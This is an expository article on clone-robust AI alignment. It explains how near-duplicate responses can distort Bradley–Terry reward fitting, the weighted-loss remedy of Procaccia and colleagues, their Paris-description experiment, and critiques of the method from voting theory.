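A language model that answers the same question many times will often produce many versions of a few answers. If a developer compares all the responses with one another, an answer with ten versions appears in about ten times as many comparisons as an answer with one. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting can then change the order of unrelated answers. They propose a weighted loss that prevents this.

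### Clones in elections

The problem is old in voting theory. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls standing for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl called Michelle. He nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a given candidate outside the set wins, or whether one of the clones wins. Plurality voting fails because clones split their supporters' votes. The Borda count fails because adding a clone just below a candidate on every ballot gives that candidate an extra point from each voter.

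Tideman's rule, ranked pairs, accepts pairwise majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that contradict those already accepted. It is independent of clones except in a few cases. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) adds a tie-breaking rule that covers those cases too.

### How one copy reverses two other alternatives

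Suppose four voters rank a over b over c, three rank c over a over b, and three rank b over c over a. A copy of c, called c′, is then added next to c on every ballot. Five voters prefer c to c′, and the other five prefer c′ to c.

| Alternative | Wins before copying | Wins after copying |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 + 4 + 4 = 15 |
| b | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 7 + 7 = 17 |
| c | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 |
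| c′ | – | 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 |

Bradley–Terry with free scores ranks by total wins, so b overtakes a. In the fitted scores, a goes from 0.13 ahead of b to 0.20 behind, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. The copy of c helps b because b does better than a against c.

Correcting for how often voters saw each pair would not help, because voters compared every pair equally often. Fitting to majority verdicts has the same weakness. Before the copying, each alternative wins one majority comparison, but afterwards b wins two and the others still win one.

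### Exact and approximate copies

A developer can easily handle exact copies by merging their data before fitting. But a language model seldom produces the same text twice, and replacing one adjective with a synonym prevents an exact match. If the developer instead merges all responses closer than some cutoff, adding one response that is close enough to two others can cause all three to be merged, even when those two are farther apart than the cutoff.

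Procaccia and colleagues therefore define clones by distance, for example between the embeddings of two texts. A rule is robust to approximate clones if, for every list of alternatives and every δ > 0, there is an ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever someone adds an alternative x′ within distance ε of some x on the list,

|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |r′(z) − r(z)| ≤ δ for every z on the original list,

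where r and r′ are the fitted scores before and after the addition. The two versions must get nearly the same score, and no existing score may change much. This is stricter than Tideman's condition, which concerns only the winner. It applies when the data are representative, meaning that the observed vote shares equal those of the whole population.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with a squared penalty fails this test. The proof uses the three rankings above with the same proportions of voters, except that each voter sometimes errs, according to their own Bradley–Terry model. If each alternative's comparison with itself counts as half a win, copying c raises a's expected wins from 1.59 to 2.04 and b's from 1.50 to 2.14, so b overtakes a. The copy is at distance zero from c, so this reversal happens however small ε is.

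A rule that handles exact clones can still fail with approximate ones. Halpern and colleagues report that this happens with maximal lotteries, which choose a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats by majority margin on average. For example, if a and b tie, a maximal lottery can give each half the probability. But if we add a near-copy of b that narrowly beats both, the copy gets all the probability.

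### Weighting alternatives by the space around them

The weighted rule needs a region S of the embedding space that represents all possible alternatives. The weight w(x) is the share of S's volume that lies closer to x than to any other alternative on the list, with ties split evenly. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a square with sides of length 1. The first two rows below are theirs, and the other two follow from the same definition.

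| Copy of (1, 1) | Weight of (0, 0) | Weight of (1, 0) | Weight of (1, 1) | Weight of the copy | Last two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | – | 0.375 |
| At (0.9, 1) | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.025 | 0.395 | 0.420 |
| At (0.99, 1) | 0.371 | 0.249 | 0.003 | 0.377 | 0.380 |
| At (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.375 |

As the copy approaches the original, it takes almost all of its weight from the original and almost none from the other alternatives. The weighted loss is

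L(r) = Σ w(x) w(y) p(x≻y) · ln(1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where p(x≻y) is the share of votes for x over y and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. A comparison with y now enters once for x and once for x′, with a total weight of [w(x) + w(x′)] · w(y). This is close to the old w(x) · w(y), so the cluster's influence hardly changes however many versions it contains.

The fit ranks each alternative x by its weighted win rate, Σ w(y) p(x≻y), which counts x's comparison with itself as a tie. In the ten-voter example with equal weights, these rates are 53% for a, 50% for b and 47% for c. If c's weight is split between c and c′, the rates don't change and a stays first.

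Procaccia and colleagues also interpret the weighted loss as an estimate of the ordinary loss over every alternative in S. The estimate replaces each alternative that nobody has judged with the nearest one on the list. On this reading, an alternative's weighted win rate is its chance of beating the listed alternative nearest to a random point in S.

### The theorem and a gap in its proof

The theorem states that the weighted rule is robust to approximate clones if every annotator answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model and their rewards are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the rewards of two alternatives differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The published version also assumes that S has finite volume. Each alternative has a free score, and voters compare every pair often enough to make the data representative.

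The printed proof bounds the change in scores by a multiple of √ε, but one step divides by the smallest weight on the original list. It should use the smallest weight after the copy arrives, which can shrink towards zero along with the distance, as in the third row of the table. The theorem survives, because the best-fitting scores satisfy

Σ w(y) p(x≻y) = λ r(x) + Σ w(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)),

an equation in which x's own weight hardly matters. The right side rises with r(x) at a rate of at least λ. If two near-copies have weighted win rates that differ by η, their scores therefore differ by at most η/λ. Applying similar reasoning to whichever alternative's score moves most bounds all the other changes. The guarantee is weaker when λ is small.

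Halpern and colleagues restate the theorem with one ε that must work for every list, whereas in the original proof ε depends on the list.

The assumption about annotators implies that votes between near-copies split almost evenly, which rules out cases where everyone prefers the same version. People who never err could still agree in this way, as they do in the six-alternative example where a linear fit reverses a unanimous preference. Real annotators might do so if one version had a spelling mistake. If all ten voters rank c just above c′, and the two share c's weight equally, c's weighted win rate rises from 47% to 55%, moving it from last place to first, ahead of a's 53%. Tideman found this advantage in the Borda count, and the weights don't remove it.

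Stable scores can also be far from the population's average rewards, since comparisons don't record how much each person cares. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no rule can approximate those averages from vote shares, even with only two annotators and two alternatives.

### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on answers to the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the annotators.

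| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

These are the rankings of the ten-voter example, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. For each comparison, the researchers drew two topics at random, generated a new description for each, and asked a randomly chosen annotator which was better. A second dataset added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which is nearly the same as food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

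The reward models were small neural networks that took embeddings of the descriptions as input, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 training runs. With the ordinary loss, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest after the researchers added restaurants to the list. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three topics were about the same in both datasets.

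Each description appeared in only one comparison, and the networks could not set each one's score independently, so the weighting helped in a setting that the theorem doesn't cover. The annotators and topics reproduced a profile in which theory predicts a reversal, so the experiment does not show how often duplicates cause problems. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that ordinary answers to the question might not fall into such distinct categories.

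The weights depended on an arbitrary choice of region, S. The researchers reduced each embedding to 1,500 numbers, took S to be the unit cube in that space, and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points. They acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. In so many dimensions, nearly all of the cube is far from any response, so a response's weight can depend more on how close it is to the edge of the dataset than on how many others resemble it. Romance still had the highest reward in both datasets when they restricted S to points whose coordinates were within a factor of 2 of an observed response's.

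### What the weights leave unchanged

The weighted rule keeps several properties of the Borda count because it ranks alternatives by weighted win rate. With free scores and complete rankings, it satisfies Pareto optimality (PO), and moving an alternative up a ballot can't lower its place. It also satisfies separability when two groups rank the same list of alternatives, because the weights are then the same for both groups.

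The rule still violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC). When the alternatives have equal weights, it is the same as ordinary fitting with a rescaled penalty, so it ranks b above a in the five-person example. In that example, the order of a and b depends only on c's weight, and a comes first if that weight is below one fifth. A developer can therefore decide the winner by choosing an S that extends further in c's direction, or an embedding that places a and b further from c.

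Weighting doesn't guarantee PO for linear reward functions either. In the six-alternative example, let S be three equal discs around a, b and c. Each alternative and its near-copy then share a third of the weight. If ε and the penalty are small, the weighted fit is close to the ordinary fit to a, b and c, which reverses the unanimous preference for c′ over c.

Halpern and colleagues say that, with this guarantee, the designer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when responses count as close. An embedding may place "this is safe" and "this is not safe" close together, although annotators would judge them very differently. The rule also gives an unusual response a large weight because other responses are far from it, even if the language model would almost never produce it. A developer who cares most about the answers users will see may prefer to give common answers more weight.

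Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that this method can give neighbours very different weights, and that the weights jump when a near-copy becomes an exact copy. In the square, the original's weight falls towards zero as the copy approaches, then jumps to 0.188 when they coincide. With representative data this makes little difference to the scores, because near-copies have nearly the same vote shares and only their total weight matters. It matters more when each response appears in one comparison, because a whole cluster's influence may then depend on a single annotator's answer. An attacker could exploit this by planting a response that takes a popular answer's weight.

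Berriaud and Wattenhofer also prove that no weighting method can have every desirable property. Suppose that one point is far from a tight cluster of three, and that the cluster counts as a single point and so gets half the weight. If its three members are equally far apart, symmetry gives each of them a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one point and get an eighth each, while the third gets a quarter. The third then has twice the weight of each of the others, however close together all three are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prefer to treat near-copies equally, and require only that a new copy leave the weights of distant points almost unchanged. They construct such weights for Euclidean spaces, but they too leave the choice of distance to the user.
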